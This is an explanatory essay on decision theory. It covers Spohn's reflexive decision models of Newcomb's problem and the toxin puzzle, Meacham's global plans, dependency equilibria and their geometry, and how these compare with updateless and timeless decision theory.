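In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for an early decision. In Newcomb's problem nobody asks for one, and the agent usually hears about the game only after the prediction has been made. One would therefore expect her to decide while she stands in front of the boxes, when it is too late to influence the prediction.

Spohn calls this the misleading part of the story. In his view, an agent who first deliberates in front of the boxes may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this by thinking about it. The predictor could have noticed her consistent rationality and concluded that she would take one box. Spohn compares her commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people have held for years without ever thinking about it. He concedes that this part of his account of Newcomb's problem may be weak, but insists that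 it is the only weak part and that his account of the toxin puzzle doesn't share the weakness.

The comparison with belief helps explain how someone can have a settled attitude to a question she has never considered. But the answer about polar bears follows easily from what people already believe about where the animals live. Newcomb's problem is harder, since professional philosophers who know the arguments well still disagree about it. Spohn says that the agent is decided early enough "simply by being rational". This commits her to one box only if rationality requires one-boxing, which is what he is trying to show.

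Spohn could answer that his account is at least consistent. If rational people are committed early, they are committed to one-boxing, because that commitment earns them more money. But it is just as consistent to suppose that rational people leave a question open until it comes up. Their decisions then come too late to affect the prediction, so they take both boxes. The usual description of the problem doesn't settle which account is right.

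Spohn's argument can be tested on his own change of mind. A predictor who studied him in 1990 would have found a convinced two-boxer and left the opaque box empty. If Spohn had first faced the boxes after changing his mind, his new decision could not have caused that earlier prediction. By his own graphs he should then have taken both boxes, because taking only one would have cost him 1,000 dollars. He could reply that he was already committed to one-boxing in 1990 without realising it, and that a good predictor would have seen this. But if someone can sincerely argue for two-boxing for decades while being committed to one-boxing, it is hard to say what the commitment consists of.

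Timing also sets a stricter limit, because in Spohn's graphs a cause always comes before its effect. If the predictor made his prediction before the agent was born, no decision of hers can be a common cause of the act and the prediction. Some earlier factor must explain the correlation, as in Eells's graph, so she should take both boxes. On this point Spohn's theory agrees with the causal version of Meacham's rule.

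### Can anyone really decide in advance?

Even the toxin puzzle requires an agent who can settle in the evening what she will do at noon the next day. Suppose she decides to drink but reconsiders when she sees the glass. She is 95 percent confident that the scanner reported her intention, so drinking is worth 9,500 − 500 = 9,000 to her and pouring the toxin away is worth 9,500. If she is free to reconsider, it seems that she makes the real decision at noon and that her decision the evening before was only a recommendation to her later self.

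Spohn's notion of a decision excludes this. Being decided, for him, includes intending to keep to the decision and refusing to reconsider it. His example is a fiancée who honestly promises to marry, then firmly changes her mind two weeks later. An outside observer can say that she decided twice, but she could not have expected this while she was decided, because anyone who expects to decide a matter again admits that they have not yet decided it. So each act in a reflexive model has exactly one decision as its direct cause.

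This explains what an early decision would be, but not whether a rational person can make one about the toxin. Spohn appeals to ordinary experience, in which people go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning, or choose a holiday destination months before they travel. But in most such cases the plan still looks good when the time comes, so they have no reason to reconsider. The agent with the toxin can foresee that at noon she will have a reason to change her mind and none to go through with it. Gauthier's farmer has a similar difficulty if he expects to find no reason to return his neighbour's help.

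But people do sometimes finish an unpleasant task only because they had resolved to, and their occasional failures don't show that such resolutions are impossible. A simple computer program could also store a decision and later execute it without recalculating. The objection therefore doesn't refute Spohn, but it limits what he has shown. If an agent can commit herself in the evening, causal decision theorists can recommend that she do so, just as they could recommend binding. Spohn's committed agent needs no extra option of the kind Meacham defined, only an ordinary decision that she doesn't reopen. Two-boxers can accept all this and still maintain that she should pour the toxin away if she does reopen the decision.

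### One-boxing through a non-causal link

Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, replies to Spohn with another way to justify one-boxing, which he considers more intuitive and closer to Nozick's story. Like Spohn, he starts from causal graphs, but he adds non-causal knowledge to them as what he calls *epistemic contours*.

In his dissertation, Poellinger defines a contour as a two-way link between variables that nobody can change separately. Each value of one variable corresponds to exactly one value of the other. A room's temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit would be an example, since heating the room changes both numbers though neither causes the other. An intervention cuts the arrows leading to the variable it sets but doesn't cut contours, so the linked variable changes too.

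If a contour joins the agent's choice to the prediction, then setting the choice also settles the prediction, so taking one box yields 1,000,000 dollars and taking both yields 1,000. The agent doesn't need to decide early, which removes the weak point in Spohn's account. But a contour links values one to one, so it fits only a perfect predictor. Modeling a predictor who errs once in 100 cases would require some further device. A two-boxer will also ask why the link should survive an intervention. Contours are most plausible for logical, mathematical and semantic connections, and a successful prediction is not obviously one of these unless the predictor runs the same computation as the agent, as in Yudkowsky's example of the calculators.

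### A decision as a golf swing

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, stay closer to Spohn. They regard his as the only earlier defence of one-boxing directly relevant to theirs. They take the common cause of the choice and the prediction to be the agent's psychological make-up. On their view, a choice is rational only if it coheres with the person's other mental states over time, and those states also determine what the predictor expects. They accept that one should take both boxes if the predictor has merely been lucky. But if her success is no accident, they argue, she must be responding to the same process that leads to the choice.

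Viger and colleagues compare this process to a golf swing. Golfers learn to follow through after hitting the ball, although by then it is in the air. Suppose a golfer with an injured shoulder reasons that by that point she has already hit the ball well or badly, so stopping her swing at once can only spare her pain. She will keep hitting bad shots, because a player who plans to stop does not swing properly in the first place. Viger and colleagues think that someone who plans to take both boxes makes the same mistake.

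The analogy explains why it helps to arrive at the interview disposed to take one box, but it gives less support for actually taking one box afterward. If a branch caught the club just after a good hit, the ball would fly as well as ever, so the golfer's bad shots result from her earlier plan rather than the missing follow-through. A two-boxer can similarly say that the ideal contestant would be interviewed as a one-boxer and then change her mind. Viger and colleagues deny that a coherent person could do this reliably, so their argument, like Spohn's, depends on how far a rational agent can depart from her earlier state of mind.

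### Strategies that respond to states of mind

The reflexive model also grew out of a more general idea about planning. A chess strategy assigns a move to every position on the board, and a player can follow it because she can see the position. But a man who has lost his glasses can't follow the strategy "look in the office if they are in the office, and in the fridge if they are in the fridge". He can make his acts depend only on what he knows when he acts. Spohn concludes that a strategy should make the agent's acts depend on her future decision situations, as Meacham's plans do.

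In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn had already pointed out that learning is only one of the ways these situations change. People also forget things, acquire tastes, get an education or become addicted, and they plan for such changes. They write notes before they forget, and a former smoker may refuse a cigarette she would enjoy for fear of becoming addicted again. An agent cannot simply maximise expected utility here, because her future selves may calculate it with different beliefs and desires. Spohn suggests that she rank the points of view she might come to occupy as superior, inferior or incomparable. Learning usually leads to a superior point of view and brainwashing to an inferior one. Roughly, she should seek the superior ones, protect herself against the inferior ones and not worry about the rest.

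This ranking would not solve the toxin puzzle. At noon the agent has forgotten nothing and wants the same things as the evening before, so she has no evident reason to regard her later point of view as inferior. To justify drinking, Spohn needs the separate claim that a decision can have effects other than the act it leads to.

Spohn argues that such effects are common. He writes in his *Application for a Koselleck Projekt* that the natural world responds to our mental states almost entirely through what we do, but other people also respond to our words, gestures, facial expressions and emotions. He analyses precommitment as letting others see that one made up one's mind early. This makes his graph of the toxin puzzle more realistic, since someone who has firmly decided to keep a promise may well look trustworthy before she keeps it. It gives less support to his graph of Newcomb's problem,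 because the fact that other people can notice a decision doesn't show that someone can have made one about a question she has never considered.

The application was for a research project on reflexive decision and game theory. The University of Konstanz's profile page *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Spohn* dates the project from October 2020 to September 2025, while the funder's page, the DFG's *Reflexive Decision and Game Theory*, lists it as running since 2019. The DFG, Germany's main research funder, had already funded his work on reflexive decision models from 2011 to 2016, under the title *Reflexive Rationality*. The later project also covers dependency equilibria, with which he extends the idea to games.

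In the 2012 article, Spohn wrote that he did not know the correct rule for an agent who expects to face several different decision situations, and he doubted that anyone did. He could still treat the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem, because each involves a single decision and a single act, for which the standard rule is enough. In *Reflective choice* (2025), he proposes a rule for the general case that relies on the agent's own assessment of how favourable each change in her beliefs or desires would be.

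## From one agent to several: global plans and dependency equilibria

Meacham and Spohn each extended an idea about one agent to cases with several. Meacham's extension, given in a few lines of a footnote, coordinates the acts of different people as his original rule coordinates one person's acts at different times. Spohn's extension is a new kind of equilibrium for games, and mathematicians have since studied it in detail.

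### One plan for everybody

Meacham pairs every possible agent with a plan and calls the pairing a "global comprehensive strategy", or a global plan for short. Let GCS be the proposition that everyone acts in accordance with a certain global plan. Its value is

$$GCoEU(GCS) = \sum_i cr(oup_i) \sum_j oup_i(w_j : GCS)\; u(w_j)$$

Here oup₁, oup₂ and so on are candidates for the objectively correct initial credences, which anyone without evidence ought to have. The agent weights each candidate by her current credence that it is correct. Under *global cohesive decision theory*, she performs the act that the best global plan assigns to her.

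In Dai's game with two copies, a single algorithm settled what both copies would do. The global rule can do the same for two strangers, but if several plans tie for best, the strangers also need a shared way of breaking the tie. If Ann and Bob each get 10 dollars when their choices differ, "Ann takes A, Bob takes B" and "Ann takes B, Bob takes A" are both best global plans. If Ann follows the first and Bob the second, both take A and get nothing.

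Meacham says the rule presupposes "something like objective Bayesianism". Otherwise he would have to decide whose initial credences to use. But even if there is one correct set, people can disagree about which it is. Suppose two rescuers can save a lost hiker only if they both search the valley the hiker is in. One candidate set gives probabilities of 0.6 to the northern valley and 0.4 to the southern one, and another gives 0.3 and 0.7. A rescuer ranks "both go north" highest if their credence in the first candidate is above 2/3, and "both go south" highest if it is below. If one rescuer is above 2/3 and the other is below, each does their part in a different global plan and they cannot save the hiker.

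It is less clear what happens when people want different things. The u in the formula has no index to say whose utility it is. In Meacham's second formula for a single agent, u stands for her own current utilities. If it does here too, the rule doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs (Ann's first):

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

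The best global plan by Ann's utilities is for her to defect and Bob to cooperate, and the best by Bob's is the reverse. Each does their own part of the plan they rank best, so both defect and each get a utility of 1.

If both agents ranked global plans by the sum of their utilities, mutual cooperation would win with a total of 4. Treutlein (2023) proves a related result in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. In his model, cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities to reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. Meacham doesn't say where such weights would come from.

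Even people with compatible aims can do badly, because the formula values a global plan as if everyone will follow it. Suppose two hunters get 5 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, and one who hunts hares gets 3 whatever the other does. The best global plan is for both to hunt the stag. Under the rule, a hunter who is 90 percent sure that her neighbour will hunt hares should still go after the stag, although she expects only 0.5 from it and would get 3 from hares. Meacham's drinker, who should go to the bar because the best plan has her stay sober there, is in the same position with respect to her later self.

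### Judging an act by what it suggests about the other player

Spohn's theory does not need a common utility function. Each player pursues her own utility, but her act may be evidence about what the other player does. Spohn and Radzvilas, in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, point out that game theorists usually rule this out by assuming that players regard their choices as evidentially independent because they are causally independent. Arntzenius made the same assumption when he derived Nash equilibria from deliberation.

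In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) starts from a joint probability distribution p over pairs of acts, one of Ann's (a₁, a₂, …) and one of Bob's (b₁, b₂, …). The probabilities represent beliefs about the players, not randomisation by them. Roughly, p is a *dependency equilibrium* if every act with positive probability maximises the player's expected utility conditional on that act.

This leaves a gap. If p gives one of Ann's acts a probability of 0, no probability conditional on that act is defined, so she has nothing to compare. Spohn closes the gap with a sequence of distributions p¹, p² and so on, which give every combination of acts a positive probability and get closer and closer to p. Officially, p is a dependency equilibrium if there is at least one such sequence for which

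$$\lim_{r \to \infty} \sum_k p^r(b_k \mid a_i)\, u(a_i, b_k) \;\geq\; \lim_{r \to \infty} \sum_k p^r(b_k \mid a_j)\, u(a_j, b_k)$$

for every act aᵢ that has positive probability in p and every alternative aⱼ, and for which the corresponding condition holds for Bob.

In a Nash equilibrium the players' acts are independent, so Ann holds her beliefs about Bob fixed when she compares her acts. The game theorist Robert Aumann had already allowed for dependence with his *correlated equilibria*, in which a chance device picks a combination of acts and tells each player only their own part. The arrangement is an equilibrium if neither player gains by disobeying. But a player who considers disobeying still holds her beliefs about the other player fixed, whereas in a dependency equilibrium those beliefs change with the act she considers.

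The game Hawk and Dove illustrates the difference. If both players yield, each gets 6. If only one fights, the fighter gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both fight, neither gets anything. The mixed Nash equilibrium gives each player 14/3, or about 4.67, and the best correlated equilibrium that treats them equally gives each 5.25. Mutual yielding, which gives each player 6, is a dependency equilibrium but not a correlated one.

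### Cooperation and defection both qualify

In the prisoner's dilemma, let α be the probability that Bob cooperates if Ann does, and β the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is worth 2α to her, and defecting is worth 3β + (1 − β) = 1 + 2β. Cooperating is at least as good whenever α exceeds β by at least 1/2. If their acts are independent, α equals β and defecting is better by 1. A chance device that recommends an act to each player doesn't help either, because if Ann's recommendation were to cooperate, she would gain 1 by defecting, whatever she believed about Bob. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium.

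Mutual cooperation can be shown to be a dependency equilibrium by starting with a probability of 0.9898 for mutual cooperation, 0.01 for mutual defection, and 0.0001 for each of the two mixed outcomes. If Ann defects, Bob almost certainly defects too, so defecting is worth about 1.02 to her, while cooperating is worth about 2. As the probability of mutual defection shrinks towards 0, and the probabilities of the mixed outcomes shrink even faster, the value of defecting approaches 1 and the value of cooperating approaches 2. Cooperation therefore meets the condition for Ann and, by symmetry, for Bob.

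Mutual defection qualifies too. If each player cooperates independently with a small probability, then as that probability shrinks to 0, the expected value of defecting approaches 1 and that of cooperating approaches 0. One-sided defection does not qualify, because a player who cooperates with someone who is certain to defect gets 0 and could expect at least 1 by defecting.

Infinitely many other equilibria lie between the two extremes. In one family, each player cooperates with probability x, for any x from 0 to 1, and both acts are worth 1 + x. A second family contains equilibria that favour one player.

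| Both cooperate | Only Ann cooperates | Only Bob cooperates | Both defect | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

No dependency equilibrium gives either player more than mutual cooperation does. Spohn wanted this result. Standard theory recommends defection even when two rational players know that they will meet, for example, a hundred times. They defect in the last round because they have nothing to gain by cooperating. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. Spohn regards this conclusion as an outright refutation of the underlying theory of rationality. He had earlier tried to block the backward reasoning, but he withdrew that attempt and decided to rethink the single round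 instead.

His solution depends heavily on the limit construction. Mutual cooperation counts as a dependency equilibrium because there is at least one way of approaching it in the limit in which a defector would probably meet another defector. If the players' rare lapses were independent, Ann would expect Bob to cooperate even when she defected, and defecting would be worth 3. Meeting the definition therefore shows only that some set of beliefs supports cooperation. Whether rational players would have those beliefs depends on what connects their acts.

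### What could connect the players' acts?

Spohn says the concept had occurred to him 24 years earlier, but he had put it aside because he doubted it made sense. If Bob's act depends on Ann's and hers depends on his, each seems to cause the other.

Spohn avoids this problem with the reflexive model, in which a decision is a variable with its own causes and effects. The players' decision situations are somehow jointly caused and "entangled", and the entanglement is a common cause of their acts, so nobody has to believe in a causal loop. According to Spohn, the players are free to maintain the entanglement, in which case they can rationally cooperate, or to break it, in which case they defect. The 2007 article only sketches this defence. Spohn had given the longer argument in 2003, when he extended his treatment of Newcomb's problem to the prisoner's dilemma.

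Extending Spohn's account to two agents is difficult. If an earlier factor, such as a shared upbringing, shaped both decisions, the causal graph resembles Eells's, where Spohn himself would take both boxes. By his standard, Ann has a reason to cooperate only if her decision influences what Bob does. For Bob to have a reason too, his decision must influence what she does, which may bring back the loop. Two people who talk beforehand and gradually commit themselves while watching each other's faces might influence each other without a loop. But if Ann can back out unnoticed at the last moment, she gets 3 by doing so and Bob gets nothing. Prisoners who first think about the problem in separate cells would need to have committed themselves already, and Spohn's account of Newcomb's problem has the same weakness.

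Economists had a similar dispute about firms. In an old theory of markets with two sellers, each firm could expect its rival to respond to its output, even though both chose at the same time. James Friedman concluded in 1983 that such expectations are not meaningful when the firms choose only once. Spohn admits that his proposal closely resembles this theory and that, on the standard view, Friedman's criticism applies to it too. He relies on the reflexive model to answer that criticism.

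Some philosophers had defended cooperation more directly, by arguing that two people in the same situation will act alike and so should choose the better of the two matching outcomes. Spohn accepts the conclusion but finds the argument too quick. Two players who both defect also act alike, and the argument is hard to apply when the players' situations differ. The same idea appears in an online forum post, *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, which models cooperation that comes from believing the other player to be similar, rather than from the players predicting each other. The post asks readers whether the concept already exists, and Spohn's dependency equilibrium is at least closely related.

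### Too many equilibria

A couple want to go to a concert together. He prefers Bach and she prefers Stravinsky, but either would rather go to the other's choice than end up alone. In one dependency equilibrium of this game, they are certain to miss each other. Whichever concert she goes to, she is sure he will be at the other, so both her acts are worth 0 and she has no reason to prefer either. The same is true of him.

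Spohn also proves that any definite combination of acts is a dependency equilibrium if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. The proof generalises the reasoning about mutual cooperation. Suppose the players believe that if one of them departs from the combination, the other will probably act as in the Nash equilibrium. Whoever departs can then expect no more than the Nash payoff. The threat exists only in the conditional probabilities, so neither player actually punishes the other.

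One could tell players to choose an equilibrium only if no other equilibrium is better for both. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rule selects mutual cooperation. The couple would still have to choose between Bach and Stravinsky, and for that they would need to agree on more than the concept of an equilibrium.

### The shape of the set of equilibria

Spohn called the computation of his equilibria "a messy business" because it involves quadratic equations even for two players. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, took those equations as their subject. They consider only distributions that give every combination of acts a positive probability. All of a player's acts must then be equally good for her, since each must be at least as good as every other. In the prisoner's dilemma, write p_CD for the probability that Ann cooperates and Bob defects, and so on. After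 one multiplies out the fractions, Ann's condition becomes

$$2p_{CC}\,(p_{DC} + p_{DD}) = (p_{CC} + p_{CD})(3p_{DC} + p_{DD})$$

Bob has a similar equation, and the four probabilities add up to 1. The solutions to three equations in four unknowns usually form a curve. Portakal and Sturmfels call the set of all solutions to the players' equations, including negative and complex ones, the *Spohn variety*. For most games with two players and two acts each, the variety is an elliptic curve, a kind of curve that a cubic equation can describe. The part with positive probabilities then consists of at most two separate arcs. With three players who have two acts each, the variety has four dimensions.

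These results quantify the complaint that there are too many dependency equilibria. A typical game has only finitely many Nash equilibria, but in most games larger than two by two, if any dependency equilibria with positive probabilities exist, their payoffs fill a whole region rather than just a curve.

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection lie on the boundary that Portakal and Sturmfels set aside, where some probabilities are 0. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency equilibria*, include the boundary and show that the variety of a prisoner's dilemma splits into two curves, which correspond to Spohn's two families. Their definitions differ slightly from his. One requires all of a player's acts to have the same value in the limit, even acts that she never performs. Under this definition, the couple's two ordinary Nash equilibria, both at Bach or both at Stravinsky, are not dependency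 equilibria. As *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes, it is therefore no longer true that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

Portakal and Windisch's wider definition lets the approximating numbers be negative or complex, which brings back the Nash equilibria of most games. It also counts one-sided defection in the prisoner's dilemma as an equilibrium. With the payoffs used here, this would require Bob to cooperate with a "probability" of −1/2 if Ann defected. No player could have such a credence, so Spohn's definition is better for a theory of rational choice, though the wider one may be convenient in algebra.

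Later work has made the equations easier to handle and the set of equilibria smaller. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) describes software that computes the variety for a given game. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) develops an idea from Portakal and Sturmfels for a concept between Nash and dependency equilibria. One draws a graph with the players as points and allows only the dependencies that its lines represent. If Ann and Bob know each other and Carl knows neither, one could join Ann to Bob and leave Carl independent. A graph without lines gives Nash equilibria, and a graph that joins every pair of players gives dependency equilibria. These are the only possible graphs for two players, so the method narrows the choice only in larger groups, and only if one knows who is connected to whom.

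### Cooperation with agents nobody will ever meet

Treutlein applies dependency equilibria to *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. If the universe is big enough, it probably contains civilisations whose members reason much as people on Earth do but have different goals. The two groups will never exchange signals, but if someone on Earth takes the others' goals into account, that is evidence that they take hers into account, and everyone may be better off.

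Since nobody knows what distant agents want, Treutlein generalises Spohn's definition to players who are uncertain about one another's *types*, meaning their values and circumstances. His example has two equally likely types. A cooperator produces 2 units of utility for each type, and a defector produces 3 for her own type and none for the other. He assumes that players of the same type always act alike. With a single other player, cooperating is worth at most 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and defecting at least 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, so nobody cooperates in any dependency equilibrium.

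With ten other players, cooperating can be worth up to 22 and defecting as little as 18, and universal cooperation becomes an equilibrium. (Treutlein speaks of ten players in all, but his figures fit ten others.) A player who cooperates gives up 1 unit that she could have produced for herself. If the types' acts are perfectly correlated, she also gets an expected net gain of half a unit for each other player, because her expected gain from the other type's cooperation exceeds her expected loss from her own type's cooperation. Cooperating is therefore better for her when there are more than two others.

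Spohn's common cause does not apply here, because he traces the dependence between players to earlier causal contact and these civilisations have had none. Treutlein attributes it instead to the similarity of their decision algorithms and situations. One could regard this as a logical dependency that needs no common cause, or treat the shared algorithm as an abstract common cause, much as in Yudkowsky's example of the two calculators. Treutlein's explanation avoids the puzzle about who influences whom, but it leaves open how similar human reasoning is to that of anyone so far away.

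Treutlein also extends Spohn's theorem about improvements on a Nash equilibrium, and he accepts that the definition therefore excludes little. To single out one compromise, he uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. He thinks distant agents might settle on it independently because plausible axioms support it. It is not always stable, since some of the cooperators can occasionally do better by forming a smaller group. The model also assumes that all players have the same beliefs about how everyone acts, given their types. Treutlein calls this too restrictive unless something such as repeated contact or mutual simulation makes their beliefs agree, and he uses the assumption only as a starting point.

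## The proposals side by side with updateless decision theory

An updateless agent chooses a whole plan, judges it by credences she has not updated, and treats her choice as the output of a computation that a predictor may also run. We can compare the proposals of Arntzenius, Meacham and Spohn with updateless decision theory on each of these points.

Arntzenius's agent compares single acts by her present credences, which she revises when she learns something about the world and when she becomes more inclined towards one of the acts. Meacham's agent compares plans by her initial credences, much as an updateless agent does. Spohn's agent decides on one act or a series of acts, using the credences she has when she decides. If she learns more before she acts, she doesn't compare her options again, so she may act against her latest credences. But she never ignores evidence that she already has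 when she decides.

The proposals also disagree about which connections between a choice and a prediction matter. Arntzenius considers only what the act itself would cause. Under the causal version of Meacham's rule, the agent considers the effects of following a plan, and under Spohn's rule, she considers the effects of her decision. Under the evidential version of Meacham's rule, her plan only has to be evidence of what the predictor expected. For an updateless agent, the prediction must depend on the same computation as her choice.

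### Verdicts in four cases

In the table, the predictor and Omega are highly reliable. They make their predictions during the agent's lifetime, by studying her, except in the second column. For the updateless agent, they run the same computation as she does. A dagger marks a verdict that follows from a proposal but that its proponents did not state. Meacham's causal version has two rows because he doesn't specify when a plan takes effect, and Spohn has two because his verdicts depend on when the agent decides.

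| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem, prediction before birth | Transparent boxes | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arntzenius | both boxes | both boxes† | both boxes | refuse† |
| Meacham, evidential | one box† | one box† | one box | pay† |
| Meacham, causal, plan in effect from the start of her life | one box† | both boxes† | one box† | pay† |
| Meacham, causal, plan has effects only through her acts | both boxes† | both boxes† | both boxes† | refuse† |
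| Spohn, decision before the prediction | one box | impossible | one box† | pay† |
| Spohn, decision when she has to act | both boxes† | both boxes† | both boxes† | refuse† |
| Updateless decision theory | one box | one box† | one box | pay |

Updateless decision theory agrees with the evidential version of Meacham's rule in all four cases and with Arntzenius's theory in none. It can agree with Meacham's causal version and Spohn's theory whenever the prediction comes late enough for the agent to influence it.

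### Counterfactual mugging under the philosophers' rules

Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs the agent 100 dollars and gains her nothing, whatever she believes about her own inclinations. Under Arntzenius's rule, her deliberation therefore ends in certainty that she will refuse.

To apply the causal version of Meacham's rule, let g be the agent's initial credence that Omega will expect her to pay. If her plan has effects only through her later acts, it can't affect what Omega expects, so g is the same for both plans. The plan to pay is then worth 0.5 × 10,000g − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000g − 50, and the plan to refuse is worth 5,000g. Refusing is better by 50 for every value of g. If she already has the plan when Omega studies her, g is 1 for the plan to pay and 0 for the plan to refuse, which gives Nesov's figures of 4,950 and 0.

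The evidential version also gives these figures, but only if one reads Meacham's definition generously. He evaluates the proposition that the agent "will act in accordance with" a plan. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks for nothing, so even an agent who would have refused to pay acts in accordance with the plan to pay.

Suppose one takes the definition literally, and let s be her initial credence that she would pay if asked. Her acts fit the plan to pay if the coin lands heads, or if it lands tails and she pays. They fit the plan to refuse if the coin lands heads, or if it lands tails and she refuses. If Omega is never wrong, the expected utilities conditional on the two plans are

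$$\text{pay: } \frac{9{,}900\,s}{1+s} \qquad\qquad \text{refuse: } \frac{10{,}000\,s}{2-s}$$

If s is 0.1, paying is worth 900 and refusing about 526. If s is 0.9, paying is worth about 4,689 and refusing about 8,182. She should therefore pay if she thinks she probably wouldn't, and refuse if she thinks she probably would. This is because, when she is unlikely to carry out a plan, fitting it is mostly evidence that nobody asked her to pay, and so that the coin landed heads.

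The absurd result disappears if following a plan includes what she *would* do in situations that never arise. Meacham probably has this in mind, since he refers to dispositions when he describes the people whom the predictor bars from the transparent boxes. Dai's formula doesn't need this repair, because a function from inputs to outputs has a value for "tails" even in a history where the coin lands heads, and Omega's simulation uses that value in that history.

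### Does Spohn's agent need a whole plan?

When both boxes are transparent, the best plan prescribes the same act whether the box that was opaque in the original Newcomb problem is full or empty. The agent can therefore decide unconditionally, before the prediction, to take that box alone. Her decision then causes both the prediction and the act, as in the original problem. Her difficulty is keeping to the decision when she can see what she would gain by breaking it.

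Other cases require different acts after different observations. In Dai's game with two copies, a good plan is "A on 1, B on 2", and each copy learns its number only later. In Spohn's models, only a decision can directly cause an act, so a copy's number can affect its act only through a decision the copy makes after learning the number. But Spohn also holds that an agent who expects to decide about an act later hasn't yet decided about it. He allows one decision to settle a whole course of acts, but only as a fixed series that doesn't vary with what the agent observes.

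Counterfactual mugging is harder to classify. It involves only one act, but the agent can perform it only if the coin lands tails, so an advance decision to pay has to be a decision to pay *if asked*. One could fit this into Spohn's model by treating the act as a standing readiness to pay, which leads to a payment only when Omega asks. The early decision would then cause both this readiness and Omega's expectation, and would be worth 4,950.

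If she decides only after Omega asks, Spohn's sketch of a general rule leads her to refuse. She starts with the last decision she will face, works out which act would have the highest expected utility in each situation she might then be in, and works backwards to the present. At the last decision she knows that the coin landed tails, so she refuses, and she can foresee this at any earlier stage. Spohn compares the procedure to *sophisticated choice*, in which an agent predicts her later choices and plans around them. He adds that it has elements of *resolute choice*, because she may also settle several acts at once.

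Spohn's agent therefore pays Omega only if she was already committed to paying before Omega studied her. Nesov stipulates that she first hears of the game after the toss, so she would have to have been committed without having considered whether to pay. Spohn concedes that this assumption may be weak in his account of Newcomb's problem. It is harder to accept here, because someone who keeps the commitment knows that it has earned her nothing.

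### Why Arntzenius is the outlier

Arntzenius and the proponents of updateless decision theory both object to agents who can foresee changes in their own evaluations, but Arntzenius would revise the earlier evaluation and they would revise the later one. In the transparent-box case, an evidentialist prefers one-boxing before she looks and can foresee that she will prefer two-boxing afterward. Arntzenius's Desire Reflection principle requires her to give up her preference for one-boxing before she looks. An updateless agent keeps that preference and acts on it after looking.

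An agent who never updated would technically satisfy Desire Reflection, since the desirability of each plan would stay the same. Arntzenius would not regard this as a success, because he defends the principle by appealing to a friend who knows more than you do, and this agent would be ignoring such a friend.

Counterfactual mugging shows that avoiding foreseeable regret and updating are separate issues. Before the toss, the plan to pay is worth 4,950 to the agent. If she learns that the coin landed heads, the plan is worth 10,000, and if she learns that it landed tails, it is worth −100. These average to 4,950, the plan's value before the toss. The plan to refuse is worth 0 before the toss and 0 after either result. Neither plan violates Desire Reflection, because the agent would regret being a payer only if the coin landed tails, and she can't foresee that it will.

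So Arntzenius does not object if, before the toss, an agent hopes that she is the sort of person who pays, or binds herself to paying. He disagrees with updateless decision theory about what she should do once the coin has landed tails, if she has not bound herself. He has her choose by what she now knows, which rules out her receiving the 10,000 dollars.

Despite this disagreement, Arntzenius and Yudkowsky correct a similar fault in causal reasoning. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky considers someone who applies Pearl's procedure for interventions literally in Newcomb's problem. She takes both boxes. Because the procedure makes the contents independent of her act, she still gives the million its base-rate probability. If half of all players find a million, she thinks she has a 0.5 probability of finding one, although people who take both boxes find it only 1 time in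 100.

Arntzenius's agent doesn't make this mistake. As she becomes more confident that she will take both boxes, her credence that the million is there falls to 0.01. She still takes both, because whatever her credence, taking both is worth 1,000 more than taking one. Yudkowsky thinks she should also consider the link between her decision and the box's contents when she compares her options.

### Spohn's decisions and Yudkowsky's computations

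Spohn's theory is closer to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory than to updateless decision theory. Luke Muehlhauser wrote on LessWrong in 2012 that Spohn had discovered Yudkowsky's decision procedure earlier, as a variant of causal decision theory. Both start with a Pearl-style causal graph and add a variable for the process by which the agent decides. Spohn's variable is the agent's decision, while Yudkowsky's is a *logical node*, which stands for the output of the agent's computation. The new variable influences both the act and the prediction, and the agent looks for its best value. Muehlhauser added that the two theories differ greatly in their motivation and in how Spohn and Yudkowsky developed them further.

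Spohn and Yudkowsky also treat the causes of the agent's decision similarly. Spohn's agent knows which decision situation she is in, and this screens off whatever led to it. For the same purpose, Yudkowsky's agent takes the initial state of her computation as known, and then supposes that the computation returns one output or another. On his account, her education and upbringing determine *who* is making the decision, but she doesn't use her choice as evidence about them.

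The main difference is that Spohn's decision happens at a particular time, whereas the answer to a calculation does not. Yudkowsky's example of two calculators, on Mars and Venus, performing the same multiplication illustrates this. Someone who hasn't done the multiplication herself can learn about one display by seeing the other, even if she knows the exact physical state in which each calculator started. On the usual reading of a causal graph, she should learn nothing, because knowing those states accounts for all the calculators' common causes.

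Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs a variable for the answer, which behaves much like an ordinary common cause. For example, someone who sees three slightly unreliable calculators show 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086 will infer that the answer is probably 56,088 and that the third calculator has made an error.

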